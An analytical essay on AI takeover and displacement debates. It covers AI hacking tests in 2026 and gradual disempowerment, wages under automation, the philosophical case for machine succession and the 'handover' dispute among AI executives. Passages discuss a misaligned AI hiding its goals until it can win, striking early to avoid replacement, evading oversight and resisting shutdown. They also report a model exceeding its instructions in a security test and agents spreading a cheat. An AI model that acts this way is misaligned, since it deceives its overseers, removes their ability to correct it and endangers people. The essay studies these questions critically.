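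The comparison with people who use AI is the weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few important tasks are like chess. If many are, "people using AI" will increasingly mean people approving decisions that they cannot improve or check. They also leave out military AI. That is a large omission because weapons turn capability into power so directly, and an army at war may not have decades to test a system before relying on it.

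### What happened in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching and a setup error gave a head start. A company with a security team might well have noticed and stopped the intrusion. But the result weakens the idea that AI gets only as much power as institutions choose to give it, because a system that can break into computers can take access that nobody granted.

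There is some evidence of this outside simulations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Simple precautions might have prevented many of these incidents, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's faith in ordinary security, but some of the world's best-informed organisations had failed to take those precautions.

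Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to help defenders more than attackers, since defenders can search their own systems for flaws and fix them first. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks attackers have the advantage, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. If he is right, slow adoption adds to the danger. A hospital has to test an AI system carefully before letting it change the hospital's network, while a criminal can use the same system the day it comes out.

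In early November, experts had still not seen attacks rise in step with the flaws AI was uncovering. Later that month, CyberScoop reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with methods that were faster and cheaper but not new. This record is too short to show who will have the advantage in the end.

Adoption has also been fast inside AI companies, where it may matter most. They are quickly handing their own research over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the speed of progress inside laboratories a side issue, because they think harm comes from deploying AI in the world. But a company that hands its research to AI has deployed it, and that research shapes every later system.

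None of this would be enough to defeat humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control. Axios adds that an AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real systems and resisting shutdown. The December test is evidence about getting into systems, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could keep its access for months while people tried to remove it.

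### Whether smaller disasters would give warning

Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, so people would have to learn from smaller failures. Optimists expect many of these. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, and regulators responded with new automatic halts in trading. Similarly, in 2026, after the security test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions, AISI published an account of the incident and tightened the security of its testing.

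AISI had the motive and the power to fix its own mistake. Warnings work less well when the harm falls on other people or nobody can agree on the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves by comparing cars with social media. Investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Even a clear warning may achieve little. The head of the NCSC described the flaws that AI now exposes as "tolerated for far too long".

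Pessimists reply that the most dangerous system would give no warning. It would behave well until it could win, because a failed attempt would get it shut down. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem. They argue that better AI also makes deception easier to detect, that developers can examine a system's internals, and that an AI which deceived its developers would still face defences outside the system. This is a reasonable plan, but it depends on detection improving at least as fast as deception, and tests are already becoming harder to interpret.

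Waiting is also risky for the machine, because developers often replace their models within months. A system that expected a successor with different goals might lose its chance by waiting, so it might make an attempt even with poor odds, and a failed attempt would be a very clear warning. This does not apply if the system expects its successors to share its goals or can influence their training.

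Weaker systems would also be worse at hiding misalignment. Suppose every generation of models is badly aligned, and each one too weak to defeat humanity has a 20% chance of revealing this. Over ten such generations, the chance of at least one warning is 89%. Over two, which might be all that people had time to study in an intelligence explosion, it is 36%. These figures assume the chances are independent, which may be too optimistic, since models trained in similar ways could be similarly good at concealment.

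Catching a system misbehaving would help only if its developers then corrected the cause. If they trained away only the behaviour they had seen, the next system might have the same goal and be harder to catch.

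## How people could be displaced without an attack

People could be displaced gradually if they hand over their work and decisions one at a time, usually for a sensible reason, and eventually find that nobody needs them and that they cannot take the decisions back. A failed takeover would at least alert people that something was wrong, but gradual displacement might give no such warning. It would be enough for machines to do most jobs a little better and more cheaply than people, even if they were not superintelligent and did only what their owners wanted. Forecasters disagree about whether people would notice in time, and whether owning the machines would protect them once their own labour was worth little.

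### Moravec's retirement and Warwick's farms

Hans Moravec, who welcomed the machines as heirs, described displacement in *Mind Children* as a change in how information passes between generations. People inherit both genes and culture, a growing body of information stored in brains, libraries and computers. Culture has always needed living people to keep it going, but machines do more of that work every year. Moravec argued that once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". In this account, machines displace people without attacking them, by doing the same work faster and so winning an evolutionary race.

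In Moravec's later book, *Robot* (1999), robots cause mass unemployment, a fully automated economy then keeps everyone in comfort, and robots eventually supplant humanity, according to a synopsis from the bookseller Blackwell's. *The Futurist* (1999) describes the middle stage as a long and idyllic retirement, in which people might still end up like pets or animals in a nature reserve. Platt writes in *Superhumanism* that Moravec thought the robots would love us, so he was not worried.

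The retirement looks less secure in the free market Moravec described, where taxes only delay the day when robot-run industries price people out of land and energy. People would therefore live comfortably only as long as they could collect the taxes. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, describes another delay in Moravec's forecast, in which machines that had moved into space would leave the Earth alone for some time while their skills matured. Finney contrasts this temporary stability with the war that de Garis expected.

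Kevin Warwick made a much grimmer forecast in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), published the day after *March of the Machines* came out. He argued that people dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster. He predicted that machines would become more intelligent than people and that networks would spread their decisions over a wide area. At first these networks could run only banks, stock exchanges and trade. But he expected countries to connect them to missiles and pilotless aircraft too, because an automatic system responds faster than a general. A sufficiently intelligent system might fire first, particularly if the enemy had one too, and the side with the cleverer system would win.

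Warwick then considered whether people could switch the machines off. He argued that doing so in wartime would leave a country defenceless, and that even in peacetime people might depend on the machines too much to do it. "Imagine trying to switch off the Internet," he wrote. He concluded that people must be ready for "a life of slavery, with human farms and maybe even human pets".

Moravec and Warwick agreed that people would lose their dominant position but disagreed about how much they would suffer. Warwick expected bad treatment because, as The Independent reported him telling a meeting, people could not rely on robots being "nice and generous" when people were not so to less intelligent forms of life. This is a good reason not to count on kindness, but a weak reason to predict slavery. People keep farm animals for meat, milk and wool. A machine that did every job better than a person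 would have no use for human slaves, so Warwick's prediction of human farms does not follow from his own premises. Moravec's danger, that people would become too expensive to keep, follows from them much more naturally.

Warwick's point about the off switch is more convincing. It does not depend on machines wanting to survive, since people would refuse to switch them off.

### Selection among machines

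Moravec's evolutionary race was partly a metaphor, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety tried to make a proper argument. Natural selection does not need DNA, and in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks applied the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI.

- **Variation: individuals differ.** Companies sell many models, and customers give them different tasks, tools and limits. An army wants something different from an advertising agency. Hendrycks expects many AI systems rather than a single one, partly because a varied group tends to make better decisions and is less likely to fail all at once.
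- **Inheritance: later individuals resemble earlier ones.** Developers reuse the designs and training data that worked last time. Agents can also imitate each other, as they did in Vaid's experiments, where a cheat that one agent got away with spread to its teammates. Hendrycks calls this condition "retention", because it doesn't require anything like parents and offspring.
- **Differential success: some kinds spread faster than others.** Customers buy more copies of a system that works well, and rival companies copy its design.

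AI systems already meet all three conditions, so some kind of selection is certainly happening. The controversial claim is that it favours selfishness. Hendrycks uses the word for behaviour that helps a system's own traits spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent never to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal. If it makes more money, other companies will want one like it.

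A small advantage could be enough for agents with the looser instruction to become common. If they start as 1% of all agents and each generation of them spreads 10% faster than the rest, they make up half of all agents after about 48 generations. That takes 12 years if companies replace their agents every three months. With a 50% advantage, it takes about three years. But if courts fine the company heavily and its customers leave, the looser agent has a disadvantage and dies out.

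One objection is that people choose which AI systems to copy, much as farmers choose which animals to breed. Wild cattle were dangerous, and thousands of years of selection produced cows that stand still for milking. The AI market offers some support for this, since the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests was also one of the strongest available. One of Hendrycks's own examples, the rapid evolution of web browsers, also supports the objection. Internet Explorer died out because users found it slow, unreliable and insecure, and their choices led to better browsers.

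Hendrycks replies that competition limits the choice. A company that has a person check every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may fear that its army would lose to a rival's for the same reason. If months pass without a mistake, the checks will look like a waste of money. People can still choose caution, but those who do lose influence over what happens next. Hendrycks adds that if buyers cannot tell the difference, a system that only appears useful can spread just as well as a useful one.

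Farm animals illustrate this. Breeders have selected meat chickens that grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Farmers did not want lame birds, but they were paid by weight, and a farmer who kept slower-growing ones had to charge more. Buyers get the traits they can measure and pay for. They have no reason to pay to keep humanity in charge, because each purchase has almost no effect on that and everyone shares the benefit.

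The comparison with farming no longer holds if AI systems come to design their successors without much human involvement, because farmers control how their cows are bred. Until then, the outcome depends on laws, liability and the number of competitors. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global and economic coordination could prevent the competitive struggle. His argument establishes a pressure towards selfish systems in markets where misbehaviour is profitable, but it does not establish the claim in his paper's title, that natural selection favours AIs over humans.

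### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument from competing machines to the institutions that use them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But institutions also need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, whatever their leaders think of them. This second protection is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

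In the economy, wages protect people by giving them money to spend, which gives companies a reason to serve them. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. Most people can buy coffee because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. If machines do the work, wages stop being the main way that money reaches households, and companies have less reason to produce what households want.

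People could be displaced without any company intending it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a firm can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a skilled person takes years to train. The system can work all night, and the firm doesn't have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions. The expectation of automation may also speed it up. If students think machines will soon do accountancy, fewer will study it, and companies will then have to automate because they can't find accountants.

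Culture also depends on people, because ideas spread from mind to mind. An idea that ruins everyone who believes it tends to disappear along with its believers, which has somewhat, though very imperfectly, limited how destructive a lasting ideology can be. If AI systems write most of the articles, recommend them and pass them on to other AI systems, an idea can spread without doing its human believers any good.

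Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a volatile and manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered later models' training data. People could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model with a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

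Governments need people to pay taxes and carry out orders. A country whose income comes from skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools. Even a dictator has to keep the police and army loyal, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, the government would lose both reasons to care what its citizens wanted. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones.

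### Why the checks might fail together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage can spread between these institutions through the same connections that might let them correct each other, such as the state's regulation of companies and voters' power over the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public opinion.

Suppose that wages collapse in some country, and voters persuade the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but households then depend on the government, which depends on a handful of companies for its revenue. When the companies ask for looser rules, ministers find it hard to refuse. Voters who object get most of their news from AI systems that the same companies run, and they cannot threaten to strike because they have no jobs. Each step was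 a reasonable response to the one before, and the AI systems did what their owners asked throughout.

Later work has added detail to this account. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It treats the effects of social media recommendations on politics as proof that the process has begun, which is too confident because researchers still dispute how large those effects are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an intermediate stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If such teams outperform unaided people but produce work that does not reflect human values, important work could drift away from those values while people officially still do it, so counting the jobs people hold would not reveal the change.

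Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, as a partial precedent for governments that don't need their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, takes the comparison further, stating that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little political power. The Gulf states are better evidence that people could become comfortable but powerless than that they would become destitute.

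Norway, by contrast, was already a stable democracy when it discovered its oil, and it remains one. This suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive when the state gets a lot of money from sources other than its people, though it isn't a full test, because Norway still needs its people's labour and taxes. The tax paper similarly concludes that governments should pass the tax while they still have a reason to.

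### Would some people stay in charge?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, makes the most detailed case against the argument. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems do not own anything unless somebody lets them. A person can also compete well by having an AI system invest for them, so it is unclear why competition would transfer wealth from people to machines. The "replacement doctrine" that Amadori and colleagues identify rests on a similar assumption.

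The notes accept that most people might lose their influence, but not that everyone would. A fairly small number of officials and executives control the leading countries and AI companies. If their AI systems were honest, the systems would warn them that they were about to lose power, and they are few enough to agree on a way to prevent it. The notes estimate that all humans losing power despite properly aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is good. Kulveit and colleagues give a much better explanation of why a government might stop caring about its citizens than of why a president would lose control of the government.

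If the notes are right, the result is a small elite with machines rather than the permanent disempowerment of humanity, though people outside the elite may be little better off.

Defenders of the argument answer that people can keep formal control of an institution after losing any real influence over it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. The owner of an AI-run company might similarly approve whatever the system recommends, because checking it would take longer than a human life. However, Charles I was executed in 1649 after a civil war, and James II was deposed in 1688. The monarchy's power faded peacefully only after Parliament had shown what would happen to a king who resisted. This precedent looks at least as much like takeover as like gradual displacement.

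A better reply is that culture shapes what people want, and wealth does not protect anyone from bad ideas. The argument in the notes relies on people with money continuing to buy films, news and advice that are good for them. But a generation that had grown up with AI companions might sincerely believe that machines deserved the final say. Its leaders would then not want to keep control, even though they could.

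According to the notes, a slow process would also give people more time to understand it and respond than a sudden seizure of power would. And if AI systems were only slightly misaligned, people could set millions of them to work on correcting the fault, so it might not last for the decades that this scenario requires. Both points are plausible, but they assume that people still have the influence to act on what they learn.

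### Conflict and the point of no return

Sociologists object instead that gradual scenarios include too little conflict. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these scenarios contain only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas people in real societies push back by organising, changing the law and refusing to use technologies. People also act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden break in social life before the machines arrive, and calls this a "social singularity". De Garis's war between Cosmists and Terrans would be an extreme case.

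Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline less believable, but opposition can fail, especially if it comes late. Dock workers can close a port today by going on strike. If machines unloaded the ships, the workers could still march, but the port would stay open. Kulveit and colleagues also expect governments with advanced AI to get better at predicting and stopping protests. People would therefore have to act while others still needed their work, when the danger would look least urgent.

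Even a severe loss of influence might be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence on AI does not by itself disempower people permanently. City dwellers depend completely on farmers and power stations, yet they can still vote to regulate both. Anyone who forecasts permanent disempowerment therefore has to explain what would stop people from changing their minds later. Lost skills could make taking work back from AI slow and expensive, but people can relearn them. Automated armies and police are a more convincing obstacle, because they could keep a government in power after everyone else had turned against it.

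### What an hour of work would be worth

The claim that machines would make human labour nearly worthless seems to contradict the basic economic principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. For example, a surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from surgery.

*AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on LessWrong, applies this principle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people can do. A machine also has limited hours. Suppose it could earn $500 an hour designing drugs or $40 an hour sorting post, and a person will sort the same amount of post for $30. The owner keeps the machine on drug design and hires the person, although the machine is better at both jobs. As long as machines are scarce, people could earn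 good wages doing work that is not worth a machine's time.

An owner who makes $500 an hour from a machine will want more machines, and so will everyone else. As factories build them, the most profitable jobs fill up and additional machines go to less profitable work. Competition pushes the price of an hour of machine work down towards the cost of building and running the machine for that hour. If that cost is $1 and a machine sorts post as fast as a person, nobody will pay a person much more than $1 an hour to sort post. If the machine is ten times as fast, the human wage falls towards 10 cents an hour.

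The principle of comparative advantage guarantees that the person still has a comparative advantage in something and can still find somebody to trade with, but it doesn't guarantee that the person can live on the proceeds. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law ensures that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that those jobs will pay above any particular amount.

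Whether a wage of $1 an hour would be a disaster depends on prices, because machines would make many things cheaper. The table shows how long a person would have to work to buy a day's food in four invented cases.

| | Hourly wage | Price of a day's food | Hours of work needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before automation | $20 | $10 | Half an hour |
| Food gets cheaper as fast as labour does | $1 | 50 cents | Half an hour |
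| Food falls to half its old price | $1 | $5 | 5 |
| Machines compete for farmland and energy | $1 | $15 | 15 |

In the second case, the worker can still buy as much food as before, despite a 95% pay cut. In the last, nobody could earn enough for both food and rent. The difference comes mostly from things that machines cannot easily make more of, such as land. This is the mechanism behind Moravec's market, and it does not depend on machines disliking people.

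In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) sees a straightforward case that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. He says most economists are more optimistic because two centuries of automation raised average wages and never caused permanent mass unemployment. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith writes that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines replaced old ones.

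The record of workers finding new jobs after automation is good evidence about machines that can do only some jobs. When looms took over weaving, weavers' children could become clerks or mechanics because looms could not do those jobs. The record is much weaker evidence about machines that can do the new jobs as well. Some work would remain because customers want a human to do it, as with sport and perhaps nursing or religious services. But if most of the workforce moved into those jobs, competition would push down pay there too.

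People might also get very little warning from wages. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, pay rises in the early stages of automation, then collapses before machines can do everything. While a few essential tasks still need people, cheap machine work makes those tasks more valuable. Once machines can do nearly all of them, too many workers compete for the tasks that remain. A decade of rising wages would therefore be compatible with both the optimistic and the pessimistic forecast.

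### What horses did not have

Pessimists often compare human workers with horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and lorries had made horses' work worth less than the cost of feeding and stabling them, so farmers stopped breeding them, even though horses could pull as well as before and were still relatively well suited to some jobs. People keep most of the remaining horses for pleasure.

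The comparison with horses is a good answer to the claim that comparative advantage guarantees a living. It is weaker as a forecast for people, who, unlike horses, can vote and own the machines that replace their labor. Suppose automation made total output ten times what it is today and reduced all wages to zero. A 10% tax on that output, divided equally, would give every person as much as today's average output per head. The country could easily afford to keep everyone in comfort, provided that people could make it do so.

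Ownership alone would protect only some people, since someone with no savings gains nothing from a boom in share prices. *Dos Capital*, a critical commentary on the idea that people will live off their investments, lists some of the assumptions behind it. Humans would have to remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions about it in a world of superior minds, and have governments that respect their property indefinitely. None of these is absurd, but a forecast of universal comfort needs all of them to hold for a very long time.

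Governments could spread the ownership more widely. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, compare proposals by how much control each would give citizens. A basic income gives them cash but little control over its source. A sovereign wealth fund gives their government shares in companies, while "universal basic capital" gives the shares to citizens themselves. The proposal that gives citizens the most control is deliberately extreme. It would also give each of them a device that can shut down some of the machines, which would restore something like the power to strike.

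Trammell and Ho take seriously the worry that governments might stop supporting people whose work they don't need, because democracy and the welfare state grew up when industry needed educated workers. But they think this worry may be too fatalistic, since essentially every developed country already makes large payments to the elderly and disabled, whose labour has little market value.

The support pensioners receive is a strong point against the idea that only useful people get fed, but it is less clear that this support would survive full automation. Pensioners spent their lives paying in, working voters expect to grow old themselves, and the government depends on both groups. If nearly everyone lived on payments from a few automated companies, there would be no large body of workers with an interest in keeping the system going. People differ from horses in having property rights and votes,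 but these are only as reliable as the governments that enforce them.

### Jobs so far

Long-run figures do not yet show displacement of this kind, which would appear as a lasting fall in workers' share of national income. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025, that share had been stable in the United States for over a century.

Job losses in a single occupation would be much weaker evidence. They can seriously harm the workers affected, but if those workers find jobs in other occupations, the economy still needs people. Labour's share of income has long been stable, but this gives little reassurance about the future, because for nearly all of that time machines could do only some jobs.

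## Whether replacement by machines would be a loss

A few people would call it progress if machines pushed humanity aside, whether slowly or by force. They may agree with the most pessimistic forecasters about everything that will happen, but they disagree about what is worth having in the universe. Evidence about what machines will do cannot settle that disagreement.

### "The next step in evolution"

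People who discuss succession often move from predicting it to praising it. In 1989 de Garis imagined a worldwide ban on artilects and asked whether one could argue that humanity had a "moral duty" to begin the next major phase in evolution, and that holding back would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale. By 2008, the Cosmists he described saw artilects as "the next step up the evolutionary ladder".

Evolution has no built-in direction from worse to better, though. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is how tapeworms lost the guts their ancestors had. If a virus killed every person and went on thriving in bats, it would have outlasted humanity, but few people would think that made the world better. Calling machines "the next step in evolution" gives no reason to welcome them if it just means that they come next, and anyone who means that they would be better has to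 explain why. The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar criticism in *Principia Ethica* (1903) of Herbert Spencer, who he thought had confused "more evolved" with "better".

A recent version of the argument compares humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to its main software. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that makes this comparison and proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Elon Musk has similarly called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". But evolution had no purpose in producing people, unlike a programmer writing a bootloader.

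People who believe succession is inevitable can also be mistaken for people who approve of it. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the AI industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people in the industry shared this view because they thought the outcome inevitable, not because they thought it good. One developer told Teslo that permanent disempowerment was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed.

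### The case for succession

Supporters put the case in different ways, but most versions need something like these premises:

1. The value of a mind does not depend on whether it runs on flesh or silicon.
2. Machines could have far more of whatever makes a mind valuable.
3. A future with more of that value is better, whoever has it.
4. People would hold that future back if they insisted on staying in charge.

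If all of these are true, people should build such machines and make way for them.

De Garis gives his Cosmists an argument from scale. People live about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and has a trillion trillion stars. Artilects could travel through it and understand it, and human preoccupations "seem pathetic" by comparison. But the size of the universe doesn't make human pain hurt any less. Scale matters only if the artilects would fill that space with something worthwhile, which the Cosmists need to show.

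The Cosmists also think they would be building gods, a "higher form of being". De Garis measures "higher" only by processing capacity, which is a poor measure of value. People value a child more than a chess program, even though the program is far better at chess.

Their argument from striving is that curiosity is in human genes, so people will inevitably choose to build artilects. This is a prediction about behaviour and gives no reason to approve of it, since jealousy is probably in human genes too and that doesn't make it good. About half the people in de Garis's audiences voted against building artilects, and they presumably had the same genes as the other half.

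Moravec's version is warmer. In *Robot* he called future machines humanity's progeny, "ourselves in more potent form", and wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Parents do often hope that their children will surpass and outlive them, but parents die because they age, not to make room for their children. Machines would also have a stronger claim to be descendants if they carried on human music, jokes and loyalties than if they took over only the power stations. And even people who would welcome machines as heirs have no right to make that choice for everyone else.

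Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn from rewards, quoted Moravec's passage in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* and argued that people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, he gave four reasons to expect it: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. All four are predictions. The last is doubtful because the most intelligent people rarely run countries, and the first leaves out the treaties that governments have agreed on without a world government.

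Sutton's view of whether replacement would be a loss is separate from his forecast that it will happen. He sees the change as a great transition in the universe, from beings that reproduce to beings that other beings design, and suggests that people could choose to be proud of it. They could, but being unable to prevent the change is a reason to prepare for it, as a town would for a flood, and not a reason to be proud of it.

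Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, sets a stricter condition. He uses "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. His tests include whether the machine is conscious and whether it keeps developing new abilities and forms of life. He thinks the current race between companies is unlikely to produce such a machine, and he wants governments to coordinate. This is the most careful version of the case because it sets tests a machine can fail, but it leaves open who would do the testing and what would happen to people who did not want the machine to decide.

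Google co-founder Larry Page often appears on lists of people who favour machines succeeding humanity, mostly because of one conversation. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing with Elon Musk at a party that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. In Tegmark's account, Page accused Musk of "speciesism", or prejudice in favour of one's own species. This is someone else's recollection of a private argument, so it is weak evidence of what Page thinks now.

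The charge of speciesism has some merit. If a machine could suffer, it would be wrong to ignore its suffering just because it is made of silicon. But equal concern for machines would not require people to die for them, any more than opposing racism requires one group of people to give up its place to another.

### The people who are already here

The simplest objection to succession is that about eight billion people are alive and most of them want to go on living. They have children to raise and plans to carry out, and even a very good future for others would not compensate them for losing their own.

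De Garis has his Terrans add that the Cosmists are "supremely selfish", because they would be risking everyone's lives, not only their own. In 1989 de Garis considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build artilects "and suffer the consequences". That would answer most of the objection, but he thought some Terrans would still refuse because the artilects might come back.

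A Cosmist could reply that societies often impose risks without unanimous consent. People who never fly, for example, can still die when an aeroplane crashes into their street. But that risk is tiny, the public can vote for stricter rules, and a crash leaves plenty of people alive to change them. None of this is true of a decision to replace humanity. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI often praise democracy while racing to build superintelligence. Even if voters approved of that race, that would not mean they had agreed to be replaced.

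Waiting for superintelligence also does harm, because some people will die of diseases it might have cured. That is a reason to build useful machines, but not to replace the people those machines would help.

Under the argument from scale, machines also have almost no reason to take the Earth. By de Garis's own count of stars, leaving the Sun to humanity would deprive them of one star in a trillion trillion. Taking another century to build them more carefully would delay them by about one part in 138 million of the universe's age so far. De Garis thought that advanced artilects would probably want to leave. Machines that expanded without restraint might take the Sun anyway, but people would then lose their home because of that lack of restraint, when the future of the cosmos hardly required it.

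### Two kinds of successor

Suppose machine successors wiser and happier than people could fill the Earth with 80 billion contented minds, but only by first painlessly killing all eight billion people. Anyone who thinks that only total happiness matters has to approve, because the total would rise more than tenfold. The same reasoning would justify killing a gloomy family to give their house to a cheerful one. Most people reject that, which suggests that they do not think of people as replaceable containers for happiness. The story is also odd, because successors who were really wiser than people would probably refuse to do it.

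Now suppose that the machines kill nobody. Over several centuries people freely have fewer children, and the last of them dies old and content, among machines that love human music and go on composing it. The objections about consent and the interests of the living mostly no longer apply. Attachment to humanity itself is still a reason to object, though people differ in how much weight they give it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do would seem pointless to them if they knew no one would come after them. Machines that continued the same projects might relieve some of that sense of pointlessness. This is the most appealing form of succession, and it is hard to show that someone who calmly accepted it would be mistaken.

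The other kind of successor is just as capable of proving theorems, building telescopes and settling the galaxy, but it has no conscious experience. Bostrom compared such a society to a Disneyland without children. Faggella's test distinguishes this future from the one with happy machines. The Cosmist arguments apply equally to both, since both are equally vast, powerful and ambitious, so those arguments leave out what most people would care about.

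The case is also a problem for the Terrans. If everyone voted to be replaced by unfeeling machines, nobody could complain about a lack of consent, but the result would still seem a terrible waste. The objection to replacement therefore cannot rest on consent alone. A few philosophers might see some value in the empty galaxy. Moore, for example, argued that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either.

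Nobody knows how to find out whether the machines that replaced people would be conscious. Some theories tie consciousness to the way a system processes information, which a computer could copy, and others tie it to having a living body. Asking the machine does not help much, because models trained on human writing can describe grief whether or not they feel any. This uncertainty is a reason to keep people around, because if the machines turn out to feel nothing, there will still be people to enjoy the future.

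### Handing over decisions

Most people who want AI to run more of the world do not seem to want humanity to end. Teslo distinguishes those who welcome extinction from "handoverists", who want people to survive but would entrust the future to AI. As an example of a handoverist, she cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. The table distinguishes four arrangements that "handover" can refer to.

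| Arrangement | Are people alive? | Can people take the decisions back? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI drives cars and designs drugs | Yes | Yes |
| AI runs a government that voters can dismiss | Yes | Yes, if they still know how to govern |
| AI runs a government that nobody can dismiss | Yes | No |
| Machines replace people | No | No |

These differences became a public quarrel in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so it is weak evidence of how common the view is. Mills also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that in life-critical cases "we really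 want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Rival executives had already spoken against the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted people "to have the agency over the future" and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued in public for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

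Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but said his view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, was "mixed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its story.

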